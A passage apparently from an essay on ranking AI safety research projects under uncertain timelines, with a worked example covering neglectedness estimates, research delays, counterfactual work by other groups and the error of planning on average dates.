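Wiblin's solution is to rate each factor while holding the others constant, for example by asking how important a problem would be if nobody were working on it. The planner has to do this for every option. A reader of Wiblin's post found it odd to split a best guess into three factors and recombine them, since each step loses information. A planner who agrees can estimate each project's effect directly, allowing for the other tools likely to exist by then, without a multiplier for neglectedness.

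An estimate of neglectedness can be wrong even if it is counted only once. Lizka warns against judging importance by a broad problem while judging neglectedness by only a narrow kind of work on it. For instance, a funder might count only the teams building monitors but credit a new monitor with preventing every kind of failure at A. Estimates can also miss work that people will do later, especially on problems that AI may soon help to solve. This matters most for C, which leaves the most time for such work.

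**Delays.** Suppose the researchers aiming at A expect to finish in month 9, and developers need another four months to install the result. The result is then usable in month 13, and with exact dates the project's value falls from 0.775 to 0.15. A four-month delay would not reduce the value of the other two projects.

The research may also take longer than planned. HM Treasury tells officials to lengthen their estimates using the average error on similar past projects. If all three projects took 50% longer, their results would be usable at months 13.5, 27 and 72. The robust project would still be worth 0.75, but the project aimed at A would be worth 0.15 and the one aimed at C nothing. The project aimed at C has 12 months to spare, but it is so long that an overrun of more than 25% would make it late.

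**Other people's work.** Officials also have to compare each option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the proposal doesn't go ahead. Suppose another group will have an equivalent of the robust result ready by month 26. That is in time for B and C, so the robust project adds nothing, and its apparent value of 0.75 comes from counting work the other group would have done. Finishing it by month 10 would still add 0.25, because the other group will be too late for A.

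Christiano, whom Conjecture quotes, similarly argued that as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, became more important, it also became more certain that someone would have developed it anyway. The same may be true of much work aimed at C, since Forethought expects the world to depend less on today's safety community if timelines are longer. But if C's low multiplier already allows for this, subtracting other people's work as well would count the same effect twice.

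**Averages.** Savage (2002), in *The Flaw of Averages*, describes the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota. Officials planned for the Red River to crest at 49 feet, an average forecast. It rose above 50 feet, breached the dikes and forced 50,000 people from their homes.

The average date in the funder's example is month 34.5. A funder who used only that date would value the robust project at 1 instead of 0.75, see no reason to speed it up, and dismiss the project aimed at C as too late. The most likely date, month 30, would lead to the same mistakes. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that calculations based on an average or most likely value go wrong when a system isn't linear, for example when it involves a step function, like the all-or-nothing values here.

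Using a single date for each candidate is a less obvious version of the same error. The first table does this, and the project aimed at A came first only because it received full value at A, even though the 6-month spread gives it only a 69% chance of being in time.

**Fragile rankings.** A ranking can be fragile even when the arithmetic is right. Lizka warns that a calculation can turn its author's opinion into numbers without adding evidence, and recommends checking the answer with a very different kind of estimate. For example, the funder could ask developers which of the three results they would install and what they would do without it. If the ranking is still unclear, the funder should say so, and report that the robust project is slightly ahead when the dates are uncertain but the one aimed at A is better if extra work achieves much more at A than at B.
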